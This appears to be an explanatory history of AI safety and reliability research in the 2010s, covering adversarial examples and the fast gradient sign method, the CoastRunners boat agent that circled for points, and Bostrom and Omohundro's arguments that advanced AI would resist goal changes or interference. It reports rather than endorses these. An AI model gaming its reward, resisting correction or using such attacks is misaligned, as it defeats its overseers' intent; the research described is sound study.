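# The growth of concern with AI safety and reliability in research and industry in the 2010s

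## What "safe", "reliable" and "suitable" mean, and where AI research stood around 2010

Research on the safety and reliability of artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of whether AI systems work as intended, avoid doing harm and suit the tasks people use them for. Around 2010, few AI researchers or companies worked on these questions. By 2020, the subject had its own conferences, dedicated funding, teams inside large technology companies and thousands of published papers. The depth of the change is harder to judge, partly because people use "safety" to mean several things, and partly because an opinion, a published paper and a change in how a company builds its products are different kinds of evidence.

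### The terms, with one example

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. As a hypothetical example, a hospital has just bought one that sorts chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia".

Reliability is how consistently a system performs as intended under the conditions in which it is used. The classifier is unreliable if it gives opposite answers for two X-rays of the same patient taken ten minutes apart on the same machine. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The wording comes from an engineering standard. Robustness is how well a system keeps its performance when conditions change, such as when inputs are altered, noisy or unlike the data it learned from. If the classifier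 performs consistently until the hospital replaces its scanner, then starts to miss cases, it was reliable but not robust. Researchers call a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use a distribution shift.

Safety means freedom from unacceptable harm, and a system can be unsafe even when every part works. Suppose the hospital's software orders the radiologist's queue by the classifier's score. A patient with a collapsed lung, which the classifier was not built to detect, correctly scores low for pneumonia and waits for hours at the bottom of the queue. Engineers knew this pattern long before machine learning. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, points out that serious accidents have happened while all components functioned as specified, and that making a system more reliable can conflict with making it safer. One accident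 in the paper destroyed a US missile silo. The designers of the silo's elevator had sized its counterweights for raising a fuelled missile to fire it, and had not considered that in peacetime the crew would also have to lower the missile with the fuel aboard. The elevator's drive failed in the last five feet of the descent.

A system is suitable if it fits the task and setting, which it may not do even if it works as built. Doctors deciding whether to prescribe antibiotics for pneumonia need to know whether it is bacterial, so a classifier that only detects pneumonia is unsuitable for that decision, even if it makes no errors. NIST's closest term is validation, meaning objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of a specific intended use.

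Three more terms recur in the literature. Interpretability is research on making a model's workings or decisions understandable to people. The classifier is not interpretable if a radiologist who disagrees with its score cannot find out what in the image produced it. Fairness has no agreed definition, and NIST warns that perceptions of it differ among cultures, but one common test compares error rates between groups. A classifier fails that test if it misses cases in women at twice the rate it does in men, even if it performs well on average. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. If the classifier had learned from billing records, it might have become very good at predicting what doctors bill for, which was the objective its makers gave it but not the one they intended. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines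 alignment relative to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole.

### What researchers measured

In machine learning, a program derives its rule from examples instead of following instructions that a programmer wrote. The developers of the pneumonia classifier would collect labelled X-rays and divide them in two. The program adjusts itself on the training data. The developers then score it on the test data, which it has not seen, because a program that has merely memorised its examples would do well on the training data and badly on anything else. The usual score is an average:

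$$\text{average error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here *n* is the number of test X-rays, *f(xᵢ)* is the classifier's answer for the *i*-th X-ray and *yᵢ* is the correct label. In the simplest case *ℓ* is 0 if the two agree and 1 if they differ. Accuracy is then one minus the average error.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) argues that test accuracy estimates how a model will do on new cases if the test data played no part in building the model, were drawn independently from the same population as the new cases, and are numerous enough. Cases from a new scanner don't meet the population condition. A model can therefore have high test accuracy and poor robustness, and more test data from the old scanner would not reveal the problem.

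The average also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose ten of 1,000 test X-rays show a pneumonia that will kill within days if untreated. A classifier that misses all ten but makes no other mistakes has an accuracy of 99%. Another that catches all ten but raises twenty false alarms over healthy people has an accuracy of 98%, so it ranks lower, even though the first classifier's mistakes could kill patients.

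Researchers had good reasons to adopt such rankings. DARPA, the US military research agency and a main funder of early AI, had watched grantees promise machine translation and object recognition within a few years and fail to deliver. In the late 1980s, according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, it began to require shared tasks with public data and scoring on held-back examples. Around the same time, a graduate student named David Aha created the UCI repository of datasets, each divided into training and test portions. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, describes how such benchmark datasets became central to applied machine learning and remained so for decades. In 2008 Japkowicz described a de facto procedure that most experimenters followed. They picked a metric, often accuracy, and enough datasets, often from UCI, and compared the new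 algorithm with strong old ones.

The procedure gave researchers little reason to study rare or harmful failures. In *Machine Learning that Matters*, Wagstaff (2012) reviewed the papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues. Of 148 papers with experiments, 55 used UCI data and only one interpreted its results in terms of the subject the data came from. Wagstaff wrote that reviewers did not ask which classes a model got wrong or what its common errors were. She gave the example that 80% accuracy might satisfy a botanist sorting irises, while someone about to eat a mushroom would want 99% or more. Wagstaff was criticizing the research as having little use, not as dangerous, but judging whether a model is safe also requires knowing which errors it makes and how much harm they do.

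There were exceptions. Wagstaff praises a team that worked with clinicians on detecting oxygen deprivation in babies during birth and reported both the share of cases caught in time (half) and the false alarm rate (7.5%). *The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms* (Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi, 1998) had already objected to ranking algorithms by accuracy more than a decade earlier, evidently without much effect on researchers' habits.

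For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) read the 100 most cited papers from ICML and its sister conference NeurIPS in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and noted what each presented as valuable. Performance appeared in 96 of them, and 98 never mentioned that the work might have negative consequences. These figures combine both periods, so they cannot show a trend, but they do show that at most two papers from either period raised the possibility of harm, even though concern had supposedly grown by 2018. However, a paper can improve robustness without discussing harm to society, and the most cited papers are not typical.

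### Safety engineering, a separate trade

Other engineers had spent half a century on the questions that machine learning papers left out. Leveson explains that engineers in commercial aviation trace each hazard to particular components and give each component a reliability target, so that the whole aircraft meets the regulator's permitted failure rate. Nuclear engineers rely on several independent barriers. The US military went furthest, after four of its 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of entering service. Investigations traced many such accidents to design and management. Fixing causes only after accidents was not good enough for nuclear weapons, and this led to "system safety", which the Defense Department made mandatory through a 1969 standard, MIL-STD-882. Its core is hazard analysis, in which engineers list the ways the system could do harm early in the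 design, trace the causes, and remove or control them before the design is final.

Little of this suited learned classifiers. Aviation can learn from accidents because aircraft designs change slowly. The nuclear calculations assume that barriers fail independently, but Leveson notes that replacing physical devices with software breaks this assumption. Nobody writes down a learned model's rules, so an analyst also has no specification against which to trace a hazard. The evaluation procedure that Japkowicz and Wagstaff described did not include hazard analysis.

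Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, see more continuity. They review mostly peer-reviewed papers on AI safety, find themes that mirror control theory, reliability engineering and computer security, and treat the newer work as a natural extension of the old. They seem right that the problems are continuous, but their review is weaker evidence about the history. The literature they reviewed grew mainly from 2016 on, and similar themes do not show that researchers in the different fields were talking to each other in 2010.

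### The long-term question and the AAAI panel

A few people outside mainstream AI research worried instead about machines more capable than humans, with goals that conflict with human ones. According to Burden and colleagues, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, and the institute later turned to the dangers such a system would pose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Their arguments were theoretical. They modelled an advanced AI as an agent that picks whatever action best serves its goal, and asked what would follow. Bostrom's best-known example is a system whose only goal is to make paperclips, which would have reason to turn the Earth into a paperclip factory and to stop anyone from interfering. Steve Omohundro argued more generally that systems with almost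 any goal would tend to preserve themselves, acquire resources and resist changes to the goal. These ideas reached a wide audience years later, through Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the open letter of 2015.

Mainstream researchers examined these ideas at some length once. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel on long-term AI futures. AAAI's published membership list has 25 names, including Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell, Thomas Dietterich and Sebastian Thrun, all prominent in machine learning or robotics. The panel worked in three subgroups and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had debated the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975.

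That August, the two chairs wrote up the findings in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). They reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup on control suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. The chairs also wrote that the biologists in 1975 had faced sudden and rapid developments, whereas AI scientists were openly somewhat disappointed with their own field's progress.

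The panel nevertheless wanted more research on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems" to minimise unexpected outcomes. The report does not use the word "robustness", but this request covers much of what the word later came to mean. Other members asked for systems that could explain their reasoning and their uncertainties, smoother handovers between automation and people, and early work against malicious uses of AI. A subgroup on law looked at who would be liable for an autonomous system's costly, unforeseen behaviour. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) recalls that the panel also discussed how to keep autonomous systems safe in new or unforeseen situations, but he was writing five years later.

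The panel consisted of invited experts rather than a sample of the field, and its members did not all agree. David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on control, told the computer scientist Lance Fortnow that machines would definitely out-think people eventually and might do so within a couple of decades (Fortnow's blog post *The Singularity*, 2009). Still, the panel is probably the best single record of what leading researchers thought at the time. Its co-chair, Selman, gave a similar account in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later. He recalled a general sentiment that developments needed careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist.

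### What deep learning changed after 2012

In his slides, Selman also describes a change of mood among a good fraction of AI researchers, which he attributes mainly to machine perception finally starting to work. Perception improved because of deep learning, which uses neural networks made of many layers of simple arithmetic units whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The core ideas dated from the 1980s, but researchers had lacked data and computing power. From 2012 on, with enough of both, deep networks overtook older methods at recognising images and went on to play Atari games and Go. This mattered for safety in several ways. Classifiers became good enough to sell, so their mistakes could affect patients and drivers. Companies also moved into the research. Birhane and colleagues found authors with corporate affiliations on 24% of the highly cited papers from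 2008 and 2009 and on 55% of those from 2018 and 2019. The new models were also opaque. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) notes that it is easy enough to look inside one, but that one finds rows upon rows of numbers there. Researchers also soon discovered adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed slightly so that an accurate model gets them wrong.

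### Three claims and two definitions

The claim that AI safety became mainstream in the 2010s can mean that researchers cared more about it, that they did more research on it, or that companies built their systems differently. Each of these could be true without the others. A researcher may say in a survey that safety matters and then spend the year raising a benchmark score. A company's laboratory may publish papers on robustness that its product team never reads. A firm may test more carefully after a lawsuit even though no one there has changed their mind about AI.

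Researchers' concern, the amount of research and companies' conduct each need different evidence. Showing that researchers cared more requires asking comparable people the same question at different dates, because open letters and interviews over-represent those with strong views. Paper counts indicate how much research there was, but AI research as a whole grew so fast in this decade that the number of safety papers would have risen even if interest had stayed the same. Safety papers as a share of all AI papers in the same set are a better measure of interest. For companies, the useful evidence is what they did, such as what they tested, what they delayed and whom they gave the power to stop a release. Published principles are weak evidence of conduct, since a company can issue them mainly for its reputation, a practice critics call ethics washing.

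All of this depends on what counts as safety. A broad definition includes robustness, interpretability and often fairness, while a narrow one covers only work on misalignment, misuse or loss of control of highly capable systems. Making the pneumonia classifier work with a new scanner is safety research under the broad definition but ordinary engineering under the narrow one.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend a very broad definition that includes any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on privacy and misinformation. They argue that many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but speak and act as though the field were about future catastrophes. The definition matters to them because it influences whose work gets priority and whom policymakers treat as an expert. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh add that the narrow usage may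 drive away people who want safe systems but do not believe the predictions of catastrophe. Toner and Acharya, who call AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all", limit it to technical research on unintended behaviour, which leaves out law and policy.

The narrow definition also has merit, because a method for handling blurry X-rays may do nothing about a capable system that pursues the wrong goal. Anyone who counts the two together could conclude that researchers were preparing for the second problem when they were working on the first. The choice of definition therefore largely determines which part of the concern counts as having become mainstream in the 2010s and which only after 2022. The AAAI panel had already made this distinction in 2009, when it asked for much of what the broad definition covers but judged the loss of control at the centre of the narrow one unlikely.

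## Experiments that showed accurate models failing

Models with high test accuracy can still fail seriously. Security researchers had studied such failures in spam filters since at least 2004. Between 2013 and 2019, researchers found them in deep networks and other learned models that did well by the field's standards. They measured the failures and published the results, so other groups could check the numbers and try to improve them.

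### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took images that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a wrong answer of their choice. Let *x* be an image, written as a list of *m* pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1. Let *r* be the change, *f* the classifier and *l* the wrong label. The problem is then to

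$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l, \quad x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

where ‖*r*‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximate search that traded the size of the change against the network's error.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) described a search for small changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. The search succeeded on every image tried, in every network studied. Altering randomly chosen photographs made AlexNet, a leading image classifier from 2012, label each one an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, well under 1% of the range from black to white, and a person could hardly see the difference. Random noise did far less damage. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced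 accuracy to 0%, while networks still correctly labelled about half of the digits after noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hardly readable.

To test whether each network had its own accidental blind spots, the team split the 60,000 MNIST training images into halves and trained networks on each. They then took digits altered to fool a network trained on the first half and showed them to a network trained on the second. The second network got 5.9% wrong, against 2.4% with random noise of about the same size. When the team enlarged the changes from 0.06 to 0.1, the error rates were 43% and 2.7%. Someone could therefore prepare an attack on one network and use it, less effectively, on another that had learned from entirely different examples.

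A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation that can be worked out by hand. Consider a model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If *w* is the list of weights and *η* the change to the input, the new output is

$$w^\top(x+\eta) = w^\top x + w^\top \eta$$

Suppose no single input may change by more than *ε*. The most damaging choice moves every input by exactly *ε*, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where its weight is negative, so that all the effects add up. With *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the output moves by *εmn*. For an image of 10,000 pixels, a change of 0.01 in each pixel and weights of average size 0.1, this gives

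$$0.01 \times 0.1 \times 10{,}000 = 10$$

Each pixel shifts the output by only 0.001, but 10,000 pixels all shifting it in the same direction add up to 10. An image whose output is within 10 of the boundary between two classes could therefore end up on the wrong side. Random changes mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.1 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the output typically shifts by √10,000 × 0.001 = 0.1, a hundredth as much. This fits the finding that networks tolerate a lot of noise.

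Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers make them behave in nearly linear ways because such networks are easier to train. An attacker can therefore treat the network as linear in the neighbourhood of one image. Training already relies on a cost function *J*(*θ*, *x*, *y*), which measures how wrong a network with parameters *θ* is about an image *x* with correct label *y*. The gradient of *J* with respect to *x* gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that makes the network more wrong. The "fast gradient sign method" moves every pixel by *ε* in that direction:

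$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The fast gradient sign method takes one gradient calculation instead of a long search. On MNIST, with *ε* = 0.25, it gave a simple linear classifier an error rate of 99.9%. A stronger "maxout" network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A change of this size is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a similar network got 87.15% wrong with *ε* = 0.1.

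Developers can also use the method to defend a network through adversarial training, in which they generate altered images throughout training and teach the network to label them correctly. This cut the maxout network's error rate on altered images from 89.4% to 17.9%, and slightly improved its accuracy on ordinary digits. The network remained overconfident, and its average confidence in its remaining mistakes was 81.4%.

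The explanation has held up less well than the method. It assumes that an image and its altered version lie in the same linear region of the network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found that the two lie in different regions, and that networks are less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Theorists were still working on the question in 2026, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

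What lasted was a way of scoring models. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a common definition that changes one thing about the usual average error. Each image counts at its worst allowed alteration:

$$\text{worst-case error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|r\|\le\varepsilon}\;\ell\big(f(x_i+r),\,y_i\big)$$

In practice nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers run the strongest attacks they know. A weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is, and Carlini and colleagues report that later work quickly showed that most proposed defences were less robust than their designers had thought.

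These results concern reliability, and robustness in particular, because the models remain as accurate as before on unaltered images. They matter for safety only where someone has a reason to fool the model or where ordinary conditions cause similar errors.

### A pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a failure with unaltered inputs. In the mid-1990s, a large project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks gave the best predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted features. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to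 a randomly chosen patient who survived.

The researchers nevertheless judged the neural networks too risky for real patients and used logistic regression. They had also tried a method that learned readable if-then rules, and one rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to send asthmatics home would have deprived them of the intensive care that lowered their risk.

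Testing the model on held-out patients could not have exposed the problem. Asthmatics in the test data had also received intensive care, so the rule would have improved the model's score.

The researchers knew how to fix the asthma error, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women with pneumonia had also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned to send them home. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but anyone could find the weight for asthma in that model and change it.

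The 2015 paper offered a way to avoid trading accuracy for readability. Caruana and colleagues used records of 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died, with 46 features for each. Their model has the form

$$g\big(E[y]\big) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Here *E*[*y*] is the predicted probability of death, *g* is a fixed function that converts it to a scale on which effects add, and *β*₀ is a constant. Each *fⱼ* is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. The last sum covers a few pairs of features. A doctor can look at every curve and redraw one that makes no medical sense. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly better than that of logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846), which are more opaque.

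The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, probably for the same reason. In the abstract of a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana's team wrote that the 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns for chest pain and heart disease. Nobody had noticed them because the rule-learning method had produced no rules about those conditions. Nobody could read the network to confirm this, but the team's belief supports the original decision.

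The case is mainly about suitability. Caruana (2022) notes in a set of slides that the unrepaired model is a good one for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients fare under existing care. It is unsuitable for deciding who gets that care, and if a hospital had used it that way, this would have become a safety problem. The case also shows that caution in the field predates the 2010s, since these researchers had turned down their most accurate model on safety grounds some twenty years earlier.

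### A boat that went in circles

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) described an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress towards the finish. OpenAI's researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race.

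The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% higher on average than human players.

DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal that is otherwise hard to reach. Shaping rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". Roughly, this means that each position has a value, such as its closeness to the finish, and the agent receives the change in value as it moves. A boat rewarded this way would gain nothing overall by returning to where it started, but the CoastRunners targets gave it points on every lap.

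OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations, having people rate the agent's behaviour, or training on many games so that the agent could infer what racing games usually require. It warned that these methods might fail in other ways, and pointed to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda that discussed the issue at greater length. A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced small environments to test for failures of this type. The agent receives a reward, but the experimenters score it with a hidden performance function that measures what they want. Two standard agents learned to collect the reward quite well but scored poorly on the performance function. This was expected, since they were not designed to address the problem, but it gave researchers a baseline to improve on.

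The boat race bears more on safety than on reliability or suitability. As in the missile silo whose elevator worked as specified, no component broke. The learning method worked as intended, but the objective was wrong. Researchers call this a failure of alignment, and of the experiments here it is the closest to the long-term worry about capable systems with the wrong goals. It is also the most limited evidence, since OpenAI reported one agent in one game, in a blog post. OpenAI called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in that setting.

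### Faces that commercial products misread

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labels a face as male or female. It first examined two existing sets of test faces and found that 79.6% of the people in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin. A product could therefore do well on either set while failing often on darker faces.

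They therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker halves. They ran the portraits through the three products in April and May 2017, with these error rates in percent:

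| Product | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A company could truthfully have advertised an overall accuracy of 88% to 94%, even though darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces and between 61.0% and 72.4% of the errors. Breaking down the results by sex alone or skin tone alone would have hidden much of this disparity. Face++ was about as accurate on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men, and nearly all of its errors on darker-skinned faces were on women.

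To check whether worse photographs from the African parliaments could explain the results, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at only the 437 South African portraits, which had consistent poses and lighting and included both lighter and darker faces. The pattern held, and Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this set but no one else. The researchers cautioned that skin colour itself may not be the cause if it goes along with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

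The audit bears on reliability because each product's performance depended heavily on who was in the picture. A product that works well for Icelandic men may therefore be unsuitable for a customer whose users include Senegalese women. Such a product also fails the fairness test of comparing error rates between groups. The study did not measure the effects of errors on people, and its figures describe the products as they were in spring 2017.

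### The rebuilt ImageNet test

The remaining experiment tested the benchmarks themselves. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was the main measure of progress in image recognition, and thousands of design decisions had depended on scores from the same test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10 by following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took photographs uploaded to the same website, Flickr, in a similar period, and paid online workers to confirm the labels using nearly the same instructions.

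Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%. When models were scored on whether the right answer was among their top five guesses, the loss equaled about five years of progress.

To find out why, they divided the difference in error into three parts. Let *L* stand for a model's error, *S* for the old test set and *D* for the population of images it came from, with *S′* and *D′* for the new ones:

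$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The third part is random variation in which images were sampled, which with 10,000 new images accounts for about one point either way. The first part is the effect of researchers having tuned their models to the old test images. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if tuning were the cause, because researchers had had the longest time to tune them to the old images. Accuracy on the new ImageNet images closely followed accuracy on the old ones, at about 1.11 times the old figure minus 20.2 points, and the ranking of models hardly changed. That left the second part, some difference between the two populations of images.

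The drop in accuracy probably came from differences in how clearly the images showed their subjects. Recht and colleagues recorded what fraction of workers agreed that each photograph matched its label, and built three versions of the test from the same pool. Accuracy fell by 11.8 points on average when they matched this fraction to the original ImageNet, fell by 3.2 when they required at least 70% agreement for every image, and rose by 2.1 when they used the images with the highest agreement. All three sets were correctly labelled, and any of them would have been a reasonable choice.

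Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) then found a flaw in the matching, which they described in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. About ten workers had judged each image, so the measured agreement was partly chance, and some ambiguous Flickr photographs entered the new test set because they got high agreement by luck. When 40 workers judged each image, average agreement was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this error explained all but 3.6 points (give or take 1.5) of the 11.7-point drop.

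After the correction, the result is no longer good evidence that models lose 11 points or more on images just like the ones they were tested on. It still supports the claim that a slight, unintended shift towards harder images can erase years of apparent progress. In a small check on CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that people did about as well on the new images as on the old. The result therefore concerns reliability under ordinary distribution shift, with no adversary involved. They also tested one model with adversarial training, which is meant to protect against deliberate changes to images. The training did not help it with this accidental shift, and it lost as much accuracy as its score on the old test predicted.

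### The dispute over realistic attackers

Research on adversarial examples had grown rapidly by 2018, and researchers justified much of it on security grounds. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected that most papers on defences assumed restrictions that real attackers would not face. In the standard setup, the attacker receives a random image and may change each pixel only slightly. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would be restricted in this way and found no compelling example.

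In one of Gilmer and colleagues' counterexamples, people who illegally stream boxing matches crop or re-film the video to evade automatic detection, and their viewers do not mind. In another, spammers compose images from scratch. The most common example in the literature was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car has to cope with a missing sign anyway.

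"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" also describes a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences made this attack easier because they reduced accuracy on ordinary images. The paper also tested the best available defence for the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, which nobody had broken under the standard rules. An attack that could change the background by any amount, but not the digits themselves, left the digits readable and made the defended model get every one wrong. A cruder attack, which drew a random line across the digit, needed a median of six attempts.

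Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, dissented in a separate passage of the paper. He argued that the test set attack treats all errors alike, whereas an attacker cares whether an error is easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. Errors found by the fast gradient sign method meet all three conditions, even if they are extremely rare among possible images. He thought the right balance between ordinary accuracy and resistance to attack depends on how often attackers will be present. In one comparison reproduced in the paper, a defended model with lower ordinary accuracy was the better choice only if attackers using the fast gradient sign method were present at least 7.1% of the time. Goodfellow also defended studying small changes as basic research, though the paper concedes that they began as a toy problem and that solutions had not carried over to other kinds of attack.

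Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, replied the following year that security is only one of three reasons for the work. The second is to estimate worst-case behavior. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a deliberate search may find it quickly. The third is to measure how differently machines and people see. The researchers accept that the small-change rule is "highly limited" and does not match real threats well, but argue that a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

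Gilmer and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument about security. The reply works in only one direction, because passing the small-change test is little evidence that a model can withstand an attacker with more freedom, as the background attack on MNIST showed. But their objection is about whether the defences protected anyone. It does not undermine the original finding, and the case for treating that finding as evidence of unreliable models does not depend on a realistic attacker.

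### Adversarial robustness in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have made progress on the original problem without solving it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles results for 186 image classifiers trained to resist attack. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images, and 75.28% when a standard set of attacks may change each pixel by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. Its robustness comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images, where the best ordinary model reaches 99.5%. On ImageNet, 30 robust models average 73.1% on unaltered images and 46.7% under attacks limited to half as large a change.

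Larger models and more training data improve resistance to adversarial attacks, but slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on 36 recent vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. Ten times as much training data reduced the attacks' success rate by 3.2% on average, and a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images resisted the attacks better than others trained on far more images.

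Much of the field has since moved to language models. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) describes even the small-change problem as "largely unsolved to this day" and argues that the newer problems are worse. Researchers can agree on what counts as a wrong label from an image classifier and how large a change to the image is allowed, but an attacker can type anything into a language model, and there is no formal definition of a harmful answer. It is therefore harder to tell whether a defence has worked.

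### Frequency and motive

Each of these experiments showed that a failure exists and gave others a way to test for it. They did not show how often such failures occur in use or how much harm they do. Estimating that harm requires records of how deployed systems affected people. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged at the outset that they did not know how common adversarial examples were, and an attack that succeeds on every image in a laboratory may never happen outside it. The asthma rule harmed no patients because the developers caught it in time.

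The experiments also don't show how many people were worried. *Ares* (2022) cites a survey in which most organisations had heard of adversarial examples but lacked the tools to deal with them, and one response was that the subject "looks futuristic". The number of research papers did grow quickly, but not necessarily because researchers were worried. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a precisely scored problem makes follow-up work easy. Machine learning already rewarded people for improving scores on shared benchmarks, and worst-case error gave them a new score to improve. Some of the people who took it up were concerned about unreliable systems, and others may mainly have wanted to beat the existing scores.

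## Failures of deployed systems and what followed them

Four failures of deployed systems in the 2010s are unusually well documented: Google's flu estimates, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, the COMPAS risk scores that some American courts use, and the crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

### Google's flu estimates

Google Flu Trends used Google search terms to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the official figure, typically about two weeks late, so a good estimate from searches would have given earlier warning. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that Google's estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

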